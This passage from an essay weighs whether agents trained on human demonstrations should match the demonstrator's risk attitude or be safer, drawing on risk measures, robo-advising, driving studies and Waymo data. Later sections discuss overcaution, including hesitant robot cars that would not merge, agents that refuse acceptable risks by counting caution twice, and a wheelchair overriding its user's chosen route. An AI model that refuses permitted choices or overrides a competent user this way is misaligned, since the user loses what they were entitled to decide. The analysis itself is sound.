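*RASR* (Hau, Petrik and colleagues, 2022) avoids this mismatch by using the entropic risk measure, which averages exponentials of the cost. The measure gives the same answer in one stage or two, because an average of averages is the overall average. An algorithm can therefore work backwards through the task one step at a time. But the measure changes with the units, which would be awkward for inferred rewards, since their scale is largely arbitrary. *RASR* therefore also uses entropic value at risk, which is coherent and is computed by solving several entropic problems.

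Their uncertainty is about how the world responds to actions, though, and they assume that the unknown probabilities are redrawn at every step. They chose this assumption because it is easier to handle, and left fixed unknowns for later. A demonstrator's aims are a fixed unknown, so an agent that treated them as changing from step to step would badly underestimate the risk. For example, a robot might cross ten unfamiliar tiles of the same kind, with a 10% chance that the kind is bad. Each tile carries a penalty of 8 if it is bad and 1 if it is not. Either all ten are bad or none is, so the CVaR of the total penalty at 10% is 80. If every tile were a separate draw with the same 10% chance of being bad, it would be about 30.

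Such an agent would also need memory, as in Lazzati and Metelli's algorithms. A running total for each of 2,000 sampled cost functions would be too much to track. But if every cost function is a weighted sum of the same few features, the agent only has to keep a running total of each feature, which means two numbers for red and white squares.

The beliefs would also have to change. The version of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning behind BROIL and QVIRL assumes that the demonstrator minimises her average cost, apart from mistakes, so it attributes any caution on her part to high costs. The cautious person would pay up to 12 to avoid a gamble that usually costs 5 but has a 10% chance of costing 40. The agent would infer from her choices that the bad outcome costs her 75. If it minimised its average cost, it would then also pay up to 12, but only because it overestimates the cost of the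 bad outcome. If it also adopted her actual tail weight of 1/3, it would pay up to 19, because it would count her caution twice. To cover both kinds of risk, an agent has to infer her costs and her attitude to risk together.

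## The argument for matching the demonstrator

The argument for matching has three premises:

- How much danger to accept in return for speed or gain is part of the task that the demonstrator teaches.
- Her demonstrations reveal how much danger she accepts.
- Her attitude to risk is the one the agent should act on.

If all three premises hold, an agent that is more cautious than its demonstrator has failed to learn part of the task, just as a more reckless one has. The premises support matching her attitude to risk but not her number of accidents, which would make no sense as a target for an agent with different skills.

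### Caution as part of the task

To choose well for someone, an assistant sometimes needs to know her attitude to risk as well as what she wants and how likely each outcome is. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) gives the example of Nate and Kate, who both like a popular new restaurant more than twice as much as a mediocre old one. The new one takes no reservations, and each of them has a 50% chance of getting a table. Nate takes the chance, while Kate books the old one. An assistant that knew only their tastes and the odds would have no reason to treat them differently, so it would make the wrong choice for one of them.

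One reply is that Kate is making a mistake. According to expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, people should choose the option with the highest average value. The theory allows some caution. Someone may prefer £100 for certain to a 50% chance of £300, although the gamble pays £150 on average, because the first £100 would help her more than the next £200. But if every pound matters equally to her, her choice is irrational under the theory. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma (2022) uses "pure" risk aversion to mean caution that the value of the outcomes doesn't explain. She points out that designers usually exclude it without saying so, because they build agents to maximise the average of a score that already measures how good each outcome is.

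The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a theory on which a rational person can prefer a certain £100 to a 50% chance of £300. A decision-maker starts from the worst outcome of an option and adds each possible improvement multiplied by r(p), where p is the chance of doing at least that well and the function r expresses her attitude to risk. A person with r(p) = p² values the gamble at 0 + 0.5² × 300 = £75, so she takes the £100. With r(p) = p she would be risk-neutral, and another choice of r gives conditional value at risk (CVaR). If people can reasonably have different functions, an agent can't work out the right amount of caution from the goal alone, so someone has to supply it, and a demonstration is one way to do that.

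Investment advice is the clearest case. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce three model portfolios from the broker Charles Schwab, with hypothetical results for 1970 to 2014.

| | Conservative | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share in stocks | 30% | 60% | 80% |
| Average yearly return | 8.1% | 9.4% | 10.0% |
| Standard deviation of yearly returns | 9.1% | 15.6% | 20.5% |
| Largest loss | 14.0% | 32.3% | 44.4% |

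None of the three portfolios is best for everyone. If an adviser had moved a client from the aggressive portfolio to the conservative one, he would have cut her largest loss by two thirds but lowered her annual return by almost two percentage points, and she might reasonably say that he had misunderstood his job.

Among sensible investment portfolios, less risk usually means a lower average return. Many other tasks don't follow this pattern, and driving sometimes doesn't. A car that reacts faster than its demonstrator can crash less often without arriving any later, so the demonstrator has no trade-off to weigh. This premise therefore covers only the dangers that a demonstrator accepts in return for something, and it gives an agent no reason to reproduce her mistakes.

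### Learning an investor's risk tolerance

Alsabah, Capponi and colleagues (2019), in *Robo-advising*, design an automated adviser that learns a client's attitude to risk from her own portfolio choices:

- In each market condition, the adviser asks her to choose a portfolio herself a few times.
- For each choice, it works out the degree of risk aversion that would make that portfolio the best one.
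- It averages these figures and from then on chooses for her.

In their main example, a portfolio's score is its average return minus θ times its variance, where θ is the client's risk aversion and variance is the average squared deviation from the average return. If stocks return μ on average with a standard deviation of σ, and a safe asset returns r, the best share to hold in stocks is

(μ − r) / (2θσ²).

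In the middle of their three market conditions, μ is 0.875% a month, σ is 4% and r is 0.2%, so the best share to hold in stocks is about 2.11/θ. If a client puts 50% in stocks, her choice implies a θ of 4.2. If she puts in 30% the next time, it implies a θ of 7.0. The adviser averages the two to get 5.6 and puts 37.5% in stocks, a share the client has never chosen.

Alsabah and colleagues assume that the client makes mistakes, for instance under stress, but is right on average, so their adviser matches her settled attitude to risk instead of copying every choice. In simulations, an adviser that asked for five choices in each market condition did nearly as well within two years as one that had been given the client's attitude from the start. It also did better, by the client's own standard, than a client who made every decision herself, even when the comparison ignored the time she spent deciding.

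Five choices were enough because small errors in θ matter little here. In the simulation, the θ behind each choice could be off by as much as 3 in either direction, so the average of five choices typically misses the client's true θ by about 0.8. If her true θ is 4.2 and the adviser thinks it is 5.0, she holds 42% in stocks instead of 50%. Judged by her true θ, that mistake is equivalent to losing 0.004% of her wealth a month.

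The simulations can't test whether real clients are right on average. A client who is always more cautious than she would like to be will get an adviser with the same fault. Alsabah and colleagues say their analysis extends easily to a constant bias, but someone would first have to tell the adviser how large the bias is, because her choices don't show it.

Changes of mood raise a related problem. Alsabah and colleagues cite evidence that investors take more risk after markets have done well. They treat this as a real change in attitude and estimate a separate θ for each market condition. They also cite a study by D'Acunto and colleagues in which an automated adviser reduced several of its users' known biases, including trend-chasing (buying what has recently risen). The same record of purchases could reflect either a change in attitude or trend-chasing. An adviser should match the first and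 correct the second, so someone has to decide which it is.

### What a record of choices reveals

Demonstrations may not reveal a person's attitude to risk, because a cautious person, one who minds accidents more and one who overestimates their frequency can all behave alike. But demonstrations should be judged against the alternatives, and asking people about their risk tolerance has problems too. Alsabah and colleagues cite an experiment in which the same investors completed six standard questionnaires on risk tolerance, and the results correlated only weakly. In another experiment, people accepted more risk in hypothetical choices than in real ones. In 2017 the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's financial regulator, proposed minimum standards for automated advisers that included following up inconsistent answers.

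Clatterbuck and colleagues reviewed the ways of measuring people's attitudes to risk and similarly found that actual behaviour is a more valid guide than hypothetical choices between gambles, which depend too much on the size of the stakes and how the question is framed. That finding favours learning from demonstrations. They also found that people's general descriptions of their own attitude are fairly reliable, but too coarse to determine exactly what an agent should do.

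A larger difficulty is that a person may not have a single attitude to risk. Many people buy both lottery tickets and insurance. Clatterbuck and colleagues also describe a client who wants to avoid risk in each investment but also fears a poor retirement. If she makes the safe choice every time, her savings grow more slowly and a poor retirement becomes more likely. An adviser that learned from her individual choices would copy her caution about each investment at the expense of her caution about retirement. The premise is therefore most reliable when the agent's decisions have similar stakes and timescales to those in the demonstrations.

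### The same person as driver and passenger

The demonstrator's attitude to risk seems most clearly the right one when she will also be the agent's user, but even then she may not want an agent that behaves as she does. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested this with 15 students in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* Each student drove a simulated 9.6-mile route. In a later session, they rode as passengers while a simulated autonomous car handled some of the same situations in four styles: their own, another participant's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. Basu and colleagues didn't tell the students that their own driving was among the four, and changed the scenery and smoothed the recordings so that nobody would recognise it.

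Nine of the 15 participants preferred a style other than their own in at least one of the four test situations. On average, participants preferred significantly more defensive driving than their own. In each situation, between 80% and 93% of them preferred the style they thought was most like theirs, but between 46% and 67% were wrong about which style that was. The correlation in defensiveness was 0.86 between the style they preferred and the style they thought was their own, but only 0.40 between the style they thought was their own and their actual style.

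The preference for caution was significant in only two of the four situations. In another, where a slowing car ahead forced a lane change, participants preferred styles that were on average more aggressive than their own. One participant complained that the car left too much room, although it was replaying that participant's own driving. The study was small, most participants were under 25, and they could choose between only four styles in a simulator that didn't move and couldn't hurt them.

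These findings count against copying a user's driving, but less clearly against matching her attitude to risk. A passenger doesn't control the car, has less warning of what it will do and misses any pleasure of driving fast. If she values the same outcomes differently as a passenger, the same attitude to risk can favour a larger gap. The agent would then need to know how she values outcomes as a passenger, and recordings of her driving don't show that. Basu and colleagues conclude that cars need other kinds of input from users as well as demonstrations.

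In *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), a simulator study of how a car should position itself on the road, participants often failed to recognise their own style and generally rated it lower than two of the alternatives, called "passive" and "rail". The paper notes that preferences may change once people are used to self-driving cars. *MAVERIC* (2023) describes a system that adjusts a car's driving relative to the user's own style, using the user's demonstrations as a starting point instead of a target.

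### Choosing for someone else

Often the user never gave a demonstration. A company might train one driving system on thousands of drivers and sell it to other people. The question is then what attitude to risk anyone should adopt when choosing for another person. Thoma's *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) considers three answers: the chooser may adopt any reasonable attitude, must adopt one particular attitude, or must defer to the person she is choosing for.

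An agent has to match someone's attitude to risk only if it must defer to that person, and the person it must defer to is the user. If one particular attitude is obligatory, the agent must adopt it whether or not the demonstrator has it. If any reasonable attitude is permissible, the agent may match a reasonable demonstrator or be more cautious than she is.

Clatterbuck and colleagues connect these answers to why people care about risk. Suppose a cautious client discovers that her adviser gambled her savings and won. If her caution is only a strategy for getting money, she has lost nothing, and her adviser was free to use another strategy. If she dislikes having her savings put at risk, whatever the result, he has done something to her that she minds, and that would be a reason to defer to her.

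They distinguish two kinds of agent on this basis. A proxy acts in the user's name, such as by writing her e-mails, and misrepresents her if it is much bolder or more timid than she is. A tool only has to produce good results. Its makers can set its attitude to risk and let users choose from a few versions with published track records, as investors choose between portfolios. Matching is much more important for a proxy than for a tool, and a car is arguably more like a tool. Their study, which OpenAI helped to fund, recommends limits for both kinds to prevent an agent from copying a user's recklessness.

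People don't always approve of their own attitudes to risk, which is an objection to simple deference. Philosophy and Medicine's *Should doctors take more risks when treating risk seeking patients* describes a patient who always chooses the safer treatment but wishes she were bolder. Makins, whose work the article presents, argues that such a patient would probably not want others to choose for her as timidly as she does. On this view, an agent should match the attitude its user endorses, which it can't learn from the user's behaviour alone.

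### When the user's attitude is unknown

Buchak proposes that when we choose on someone else's behalf, we should follow their attitude to risk if we know it, and otherwise assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. Clatterbuck and colleagues quote her example of a driver who finds that her back seat belts don't work. The driver needs her passengers' permission to drive them without belts, but she doesn't need it to fix the belts and arrive late, even if they would all have preferred to take the risk.

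Under this rule, an agent that knows its user's attitude to risk should match it, but an agent that has only other people's demonstrations should usually be more cautious than they were. In the driving study by Singh and colleagues, some of the ten participants were strongly averse to risk and others were nearly neutral. Under the rule, a car that learned from all ten and then carried a stranger should drive like the most cautious participant, provided that her caution was reasonable.

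Clatterbuck and colleagues object that caution also harms people. A client whose adviser is too timid loses the chance of gains she wanted, and it isn't obvious why she has less to complain about than a client who loses money she already had. Treating losses as worse than missed gains is already a form of risk aversion, so the argument for the rule is partly circular. The objection is stronger for money than for injuries, because few people would see a faster trip and a broken neck as comparable. The rule also needs a limit on how much caution is reasonable, since the most cautious choice for a car is not to drive at all.

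Buchak (2026) now ties the question to the fair distribution of benefits and burdens across people, and uses this to derive principles for cases where people's risk attitudes are known and cases where they are unknown. The default is more controversial where a choice affects people who don't yet exist. In *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Mogensen argues against the claim that respect for others' risk attitudes requires caution on behalf of future generations.

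People's own behaviour doesn't provide a clear default either. *I can take the risk, but you should be safe* (Stone, Choi and colleagues, 2013) reports earlier findings that people make riskier choices for others than for themselves where risk-taking is valued, and notes that one theory predicts the reverse where physical safety is at stake. A person demonstrating a task for herself may therefore show the agent a different level of risk from the one she would choose for someone else.

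### Risks to bystanders

In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed a pedestrian at night. According to Clatterbuck and colleagues, the car detected something ahead 5.6 seconds before the impact, then repeatedly changed its classification between a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. Uber had disabled an automatic braking system and replaced it with one that delayed hard braking by a second to rule out false alarms. At 39 miles an hour, the car would travel about 17 metres in that second. It sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before it hit her.

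The US National Transportation Safety Board named the test driver's distraction by her phone as the probable cause, and the board's chair also blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture". The case bears on matching because of the braking delay, which reduced unnecessary emergency stops but slowed reactions in real emergencies. Uber and the people in its cars benefited, while people on the road bore much of the danger. The company chose this trade-off, so this was not a failure of imitation. But a car could learn a similar delay from a demonstrator who hated braking unnecessarily, and it would take just as little account of the pedestrian's attitude to risk.

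Matching a cautious person doesn't solve this problem, because she may be cautious about the wrong thing. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a user who is very averse to the risk of being late. Her car calculates that driving 30 miles an hour over the speed limit gives it the best chance of arriving on time. Giving more weight to her worst outcomes makes this car more dangerous to everyone else.

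A defender of matching can answer that most drivers care about pedestrians and drive accordingly, and that society already lets drivers decide, within limits, how much danger to impose on others. A car that drove like an ordinary careful driver would add no new kind of risk. This is a fair defence of matching within the limits that apply to human drivers. But the justification comes from those limits rather than from the demonstrator's authority over a stranger's safety, and it gives a manufacturer no reason to reject a safer car.

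### One driver or a whole fleet

Thoma describes a further difficulty, which remains even if everyone affected has the same attitude to risk. An artificial agent may act on behalf of a low-level agent, such as the owner of one car, or a high-level agent, such as the manufacturer or a regulator. She argues that these two kinds of agent should often make opposite choices.

In one of Thoma's examples, a rescue centre can send its team to an accident where it will certainly save one person, or to another where it has a 50% chance of saving three people and will otherwise save nobody. Many people would save the one, and Thoma finds this neither irrational nor immoral. But if a designer has to set a policy for 100 such independent cases, the safe policy saves 100 people, while the risky one saves 150 on average and has less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100.

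The designer can prefer the risky policy even with the same attitude to risk as the individual rescuer. Suppose both judge by CVaR at 5%. In a single case, the risky choice saves nobody in the worst 5% of outcomes, so the rescuer saves the one person instead. Over 100 cases, the worst 5% of totals for the risky choice still average about 119 people saved, compared with 100 for the safe choice, so the designer sends the team to the riskier accident every time. An agent that has learned its demonstrator's attitude perfectly therefore still needs to know whether to apply it to each decision separately or to all of them together.

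In another of Thoma's examples, a car approaches a stumbling pedestrian. If it stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing one person. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of colliding with another car and killing two.

| | Stay in lane | Change lanes |
|---|---|---|
| Average deaths in one case | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Most deaths possible in one case | 1 | 2 |
| CVaR at 5% in one case | 0.06 | 0.04 |
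| Average deaths in 100,000 cases | 300 | 200 |

Thoma expects many people to stay in their lane to avoid any chance of killing two people. That choice requires more extreme risk aversion than methods in this field usually assume, since minimising conditional value at risk (CVaR) means changing lanes unless the measure covers less than the worst 0.2% of cases. For a manufacturer whose cars face 100,000 such cases, changing lanes would save about 100 lives.

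Thoma concludes that a car acting for its owner should be able to share the owner's attitude to risk, perhaps through a setting, but that a car acting for the manufacturer or society should be risk-neutral in each decision. On the high-level view, then, the car should not match a cautious demonstrator, but it also should not be more cautious than a risk-neutral one.

Thoma doesn't claim that either view is right everywhere. The low-level view allows for reasonable disagreement about risk and avoids holding owners responsible for choices that make sense only for a whole fleet, but it almost certainly leads to a worse total outcome than the high-level view. Under the high-level view, though, companies or governments decide matters that used to be up to individuals, and owners may have to live with the results of choices they would never have made.

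Her calculation assumes that the cases are independent, which they may not be if the cars run the same software. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the software underestimates the danger of changing lanes, in which case the true chance of a collision is 0.5% in all 100,000 cases. Changing lanes still causes fewer deaths on average than staying in lane, 240 against 300. But there is now a 5% chance of about 1,000 deaths, and repeating the decision doesn't reduce that chance. A regulator who judges by CVaR at 5% would keep the cars in their lanes. Risk neutrality in individual decisions therefore follows from the high-level view only when the errors average out across cases.

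### Predictable behaviour

Other reasons for matching are practical and don't depend on whose attitude to risk has authority. One is that people find it easier to deal with an agent that behaves as they expect. Drivers constantly rely on guesses about what others will do. Clatterbuck and colleagues recall that in 2016 one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus because it wrongly predicted that the bus would give way. People can make the same mistake about a machine, and a car that brakes where no human driver would may surprise the driver behind.

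Unusual caution can therefore be dangerous. Clatterbuck and colleagues mention that traffic in Chicago sometimes moves 20 miles an hour above the speed limit, so to keep up, careful drivers have to go faster than they think is safe. But other road users care whether the agent behaves like the traffic around it, which may be quite unlike a particular demonstrator. They also see only its outward behaviour. A car can keep a normal speed and distance and still be safer than its demonstrator because it watches every direction at once and never gets tired.

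The best way to be predictable may change as machines become more common. Thoma notes in *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (2021), an article for the London School of Economics, that a designer of many cars can ask which set of driving styles is safest for everybody when the cars interact. An individual owner has to take the other cars' behaviour as given. If most cars on a road were autonomous, a common standard could make them easier to predict than thousands of cars that each copy a different driver.

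Matching is less helpful for making an agent predictable to its own user, because it relies on the user knowing how she herself behaves. About half of the participants in Basu and colleagues' study failed to recognise their own driving. They might learn more about how a car will behave from its published track record than from an assurance that it drives as they do.

### Staying close to the demonstrations

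An agent that copies its demonstrator stays mostly in situations she encountered, where the recordings show what happened. An agent that looks for something safer may find a policy that seems safe only because nobody has tried it. Suppose the demonstrator's route leads to a crash on 2% of trips, and the agent's model predicts a crash on 1% of trips for a route that no recording covers. Suppose also that if the model is wrong, the new route's true crash rate is 20%. The new route is then safer on average only if the chance that the model is wrong is below about 5%, and the agent may have no good way to estimate that chance.

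This is a reason to copy the demonstrator's actions, or at least to visit the same situations, but not to match her attitude to risk. These goals can conflict, since a more skilled agent with her attitude may drive faster than she ever did. Staying close to the demonstrations also doesn't protect the agent when conditions change, as they did for the drone trained in still air. This reason also matters less as other evidence accumulates. If engineers test the new route 10,000 times and the car crashes on 1% of trips, the lack of demonstrations is no longer a reason to avoid it.

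## The argument for seeking safer policies

The case for an agent that is safer than its demonstrator has four premises:

- Demonstrators take risks they would not endorse, because they make mistakes or misjudge the odds.
- Recordings of ordinary behaviour leave out rare disasters.
- The agent has knowledge or abilities that allow it to take less risk.
- Too much risk costs more than too much caution.

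Nobody needs all four to prefer a policy that is safer and no worse in other ways. The last one matters when the safer policy has a drawback, such as a later arrival.

### Risks that people would not endorse

Some of the danger in human driving comes from lapses. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a summary of a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, quotes the institute's president as saying that human drivers "can be impaired or drowsy or suffer lapses in attention". Few people would, on reflection, defend texting at the wheel as an acceptable risk, so an agent that doesn't copy such lapses isn't overriding drivers' judgement.

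Misjudged odds are harder to classify. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) asked 30 people to imagine returning a rental car and approaching a yellow traffic light. They could accelerate and risk a $500 ticket for running a red light, or stop and pay a fine for returning the car late. In one version the light would turn red 95% of the time, and in another only 5%. Stopping had the lower average cost at 95% and accelerating had the lower average cost at 5%, but most people stopped in both cases. Most also stopped whether they had eight seconds or unlimited time to decide, and whether they were told nothing about the odds, given a percentage, or told how often the light had turned red for earlier cars.

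Kwon and colleagues explain this with cumulative prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics in which people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. A loss with probability p counts as if its probability were

w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ),

where δ is between 0 and 1, and a lower δ means more distortion. With δ at 0.7, for example, a 5% chance counts as about 11%. In the model they fitted, drivers in the 5% case overestimated both the chance of a red light and the cost of running it.

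If these were errors, they were on the side of caution. An agent that corrected them would accelerate where the demonstrator stopped, so correcting a demonstrator's misjudgements can make the agent less safe than the demonstrator. Kwon and colleagues also tested their model on overly aggressive drivers, but those drivers were all simulated.

It's also doubtful that these people were wrong about the odds, since most of them still stopped when they had just read that the chance was 5%. They may have known the chance and given it extra weight anyway, which can be rational on Buchak's theory. Or they may object to running red lights whatever the fine. A second experiment has a similar weakness. People chose between building a stable tower of cups, worth 20 points, and an unstable one, worth 105 points, that collapsed 80% of the time. Most chose the stable tower, which Kwon and colleagues call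 suboptimal. But the unstable tower was worth only 21 points on average, so even a very slight aversion to risk would explain the choice.

The premise is therefore sound for lapses and slips. When demonstrators misjudge the odds, it supports correcting both overestimates and underestimates of risk, so a designer who wants to correct only the dangerous errors needs a further reason.

### Disasters missing from the recordings

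If a task ends in disaster once in 1,000 runs, the chance that 100 demonstrations contain no disaster is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. Only one of the 100 falls in the worst 1%, so any estimate of CVaR at 1% depends on a single run. Suppose the loss is 10 in an ordinary run and 10,000 in a disaster. A tenth of the worst 1% of runs are disasters, so the true CVaR is 1,009. The estimate from 100 runs is 10 if they include no disasters and 10,000 if they include at least one. It would take about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a disaster.

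Serious car crashes are much rarer than that. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, estimates that human drivers in the areas it serves have 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles. Most people drive less than a million miles in their lifetime, and recordings of a million miles of human driving would have about an 81% chance of containing no such crash.

However, demonstrators may act to avoid a disaster that never happens in the recordings. A driver slows down before a blind bend because something might be coming, even if nothing came while she was recording. An agent that copies her actions also slows down, even though the recordings don't show the reason, but an agent that learns only from her results may learn to take the bend at full speed. In those results, slowing down caused a delay and had no benefit.

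The absence of disasters from the recordings is therefore a strong objection to matching outcomes but a much weaker one to copying actions. It's also a problem for an agent that tries to be safer, because the recordings can't teach it how to avoid those disasters. It needs crash reports, a simulator or a person who can point out the dangers. If the demonstrator has never met or heard of a danger, her behaviour contains no precautions against it either, and only outside information can help.

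### What the agent knows and can do

Driverless cars provide the best evidence that machines can do a risky everyday job more safely than people. IIHS researchers used data from 2021 to 2024 to count crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Per mile, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers in the same places, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The 68% figure varied a lot between cities. Waymo's cars had 76% fewer reportable crashes in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

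This supports the premise, with two reservations. The comparison is with human drivers in general, including drunk and exhausted ones, and a demonstrator chosen for careful driving may be much safer than average. The results also show how safe a driverless car can be, but not how much of that safety an agent could achieve by learning from demonstrations.

An agent that is safer overall can still be worse at particular things. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* describes cars that slowed or stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and then drove past it. The Austin school district recorded 19 violations, one while a student was crossing the street. Waymo updated its software, but the US road safety regulator says most of the incidents it is investigating happened after the company reported the update complete. Waymo says it has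 received no citations since March 2026. Careful human drivers know to wait for a school bus, so an agent would do well to copy them on this point.

The premise also doesn't determine how the agent should use its abilities, since a more skilled driver may have reason to drive faster rather than crash less often.

### Unequal costs of error

People who favour caution often point out that a crash is far worse than a late arrival. This is a better argument for making the agent more cautious than the demonstrator when the agent is unsure how much caution is right. On its own, it isn't enough, because the demonstrator also knew that a crash is worse, and her driving already reflects that.

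Suppose an agent thinks the best gap behind another car is somewhere between 20 and 40 metres, with every distance equally likely, and each metre too few is four times as bad as each metre too many. Average harm is lowest when the gap has a 4/(4 + 1), or 80%, chance of being enough, so the agent should keep a gap of 36 metres. If both errors were equally bad, it should keep a gap of 30 metres.

The extra six metres compensate for the agent's uncertainty about the best gap. If the agent learned that the best gap was between 28 and 32 metres, it should keep 31.2. If it learned that the best gap was exactly 30 metres, it should keep 30, however bad a crash would be. So this premise supports extra caution mostly for agents that have little information, and the extra distance should shrink as they learn.

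The strength of the premise also depends on the task. It is much stronger for a car than for a vacuuming robot. For an ambulance, where a patient can die if it arrives late, it isn't obvious which error is worse.

### From hesitant merging to assertive driving

Excessive caution can also cause collisions. Transport Topics' 2017 article *It's No Use Honking. The Robot at the Wheel Can't Hear You* describes how human drivers in California kept running into driverless test cars at low speed. It attributes this to a clash between people who treat traffic laws as guidelines and cars that obey them strictly. SlashGear's *Waymo's Autonomous Cars Are Leaving Human Drivers Furious* relays a 2018 report hinting that the cars were also hit because they sometimes braked hard as a defensive reaction, which the driver behind may not have expected.

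Real cars have behaved much like Brown and colleagues' example of a car that never merges onto a busy highway. In April 2018, according to The Truth About Cars' *Thwarted on the On-ramp* (2018), a Waymo car on a slip road missed several chances to merge and took an exit instead. Later that year, observers timed a Waymo van taking 83 seconds to change lanes in moderate traffic. The Truth About Cars' *Work in Progress* (2018) adds that these repeated, hesitant attempts seemed to confuse other drivers, and that one passenger's van sometimes missed its exit.

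By 2025, Waymo's cars were driving more assertively. In June, SFist (2025) reported that they had begun to roll forward at crosswalks when a pedestrian had nearly reached the other side. In December, Katherine Bindley (2025) confirmed in the Wall Street Journal article *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* that the change was deliberate. A senior product director at Waymo told her that the company wanted its cars to be "confidently assertive" because passive cars disrupt traffic, and that it could not have expanded in San Francisco otherwise. The cars now cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck, as a human driver would. One regular passenger told Bindley that she used to avoid taking a Waymo downtown but no longer does. A pedestrian preferred the old style, and described a car that started to accelerate as soon as he had passed in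 front of it.

Assertive driving does not seem to have made the cars more dangerous. The IIHS data end before the change, but Waymo's own figures allow a rough estimate. Waymo reported 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over its first 170 million driverless miles, and the same reduction over its first 271 million, as of June 2026. The reduction over the 100 million miles in between must therefore also have been about 82%, provided that the human rate used for comparison stayed about the same. The fleet was covering more than 4 million miles a week, so it drove those miles in roughly the first half of 2026, after the change.

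This isn't a controlled test. Waymo probably changed other things in its software, and without a group of cars that kept the old style, nobody can say whether the reduction would otherwise have been larger. The figures also cover only urban roads that the company has already mapped, because the cars drive nowhere else (Quartz, 2026). But they don't suggest that assertive driving caused a large increase in injuries.

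Waymo's smallest improvement over human drivers is in rear-end crashes. Its cars have 48% fewer rear-end crashes with injuries than expected at the human rate, compared with 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. Hesitant driving could contribute to this gap, but a car also has little control over the driver behind it.

Hesitation is therefore different from safety. The objection applies to an agent that keeps its distance from everything, but not to one that minimises harm to everybody, including the drivers behind it. Such an agent still has reason to study demonstrations, because people's behaviour is good evidence that some risks are worth taking. Waymo's cars became more useful partly by doing what human drivers do.

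### Counting the demonstrator's caution twice

An agent can also become too cautious because of how it interprets a cautious demonstrator. Suppose she has a tail weight of 0.2 on CVaR at 20% and must choose between Safe, which always costs 10, and Risky, which costs 40 in an accident and 5 otherwise. Safe scores 10 + 0.2 × 10 = 12. If an accident has a 10% probability, Risky scores 8.5 + 0.2 × 22.5 = 13, so she chooses Safe, which has the lower score.

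An agent that assumes she is risk-neutral concludes that an accident must cost her at least 55. Suppose the probability of an accident then falls to 8%. For her, Risky now has an average cost of 7.8 and a CVaR of 19, so it scores 7.8 + 0.2 × 19 = 11.6, and she accepts the risk. If the agent uses the inferred cost of 55 and adds the same tail weight of 0.2 to be careful, it gets an average of 9 and a CVaR of 25. Risky then scores 14, and the agent refuses it because it has counted her caution twice, in the cost of the accident and in the tail weight.

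| | Cost of an accident | Tail weight | Safe | Risky at 8% | Accepts Risky up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 40 | 0.2 | 12 | 11.6 | 8.6% |
| Agent that counts caution twice | 55 | 0.2 | 12 | 14 | 6% |
| Agent with no tail weight | 55 | 0 | 10 | 9 | 10% |

More demonstrations of the same kind make this worse. If the agent saw enough choices to learn that she switches at a probability of exactly 8.6%, it would infer an accident cost of about 63. With the tail weight added, it would refuse any risk above 5.1%. The agent with no tail weight would now switch where she does.

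An agent that assumes its demonstrator is risk-neutral adds the most caution when she was already careful and too little when she was reckless. Someone who prefers too much caution to too little therefore can't defend all of its mistakes. Suppose a reckless demonstrator chooses Risky even when the probability of an accident is 25%. The agent concludes that an accident costs her at most 25. Using that figure with a tail weight of 0.2, it accepts any accident probability up to 15%, whereas a risk-neutral person who put the cost of an accident at its true value of 40 would stop at 14.3%.

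BROIL has a related problem, since it overestimates the costs it guards against when the demonstrator is careful and underestimates them when she is reckless. If an agent can't infer her costs and her attitude to risk together from her behaviour, it can get the cost of an accident from another source, such as insurance claims.

### Who sets the level of caution

An agent that matches its demonstrator adopts her level of caution. If it aims to be safer, somebody has to decide how much safer. BROIL has the user choose this as a number between 0 and 1, and no experiment can show that 0.3 is right and 0.5 is wrong. Brown and colleagues warn that people may set or interpret such trade-offs incorrectly, and that the resulting policy may not match their intuition about safe behaviour.

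One reply is that matching still requires someone to choose a level of risk, because someone has to choose the demonstrators. The drivers in Singh and colleagues' study differed widely in how much risk they took. A company that trains its cars on taxi drivers has chosen a level of risk, as has one that sets a parameter, but the choice of drivers is harder for outsiders to see.

It also helps to state the level of safety as the travel time added for each crash prevented. Suppose a larger safety margin adds one minute to every trip and lowers the probability of a crash from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 200,000. Preventing one crash then takes 200,000 trips on average, which adds 200,000 minutes, or about 140 days, of travel time. Whether that's worth it depends on how bad the crash would be, and people can debate this in public in a way they can't debate a tail weight.

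This doesn't settle who should choose the agent's level of risk. Waymo set the level of assertiveness for its passengers and for everyone who shares a road with its cars, and the pedestrian who preferred the old style had no say. A one-sided limit, which requires the agent's CVaR to be no worse than the demonstrator's, sets a maximum level of risk but doesn't determine how far below it the agent should go.

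### Overriding a competent person's choice

Suppose a man teaches a robotic wheelchair to take a steep ramp instead of a long detour. He knows the chair could tip over, and he accepts the risk because he values the time and independence. If the chair learns the way to his office but always takes the detour to protect him, it overrides a decision that was his to make, even if the detour is safer than the route he demonstrated.

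The objection is strong here because he knows the odds, bears the risk himself and approves of taking it. It is weaker when any of these conditions is missing. If the chair could roll into people at the bottom of the ramp, avoiding the ramp to protect them isn't paternalism. If he tips the chair because his hand slips on the control, he didn't choose that risk, so steadying the chair doesn't override his choice. If he thinks the ramp is much less steep than it is, the chair can warn him and let him decide.

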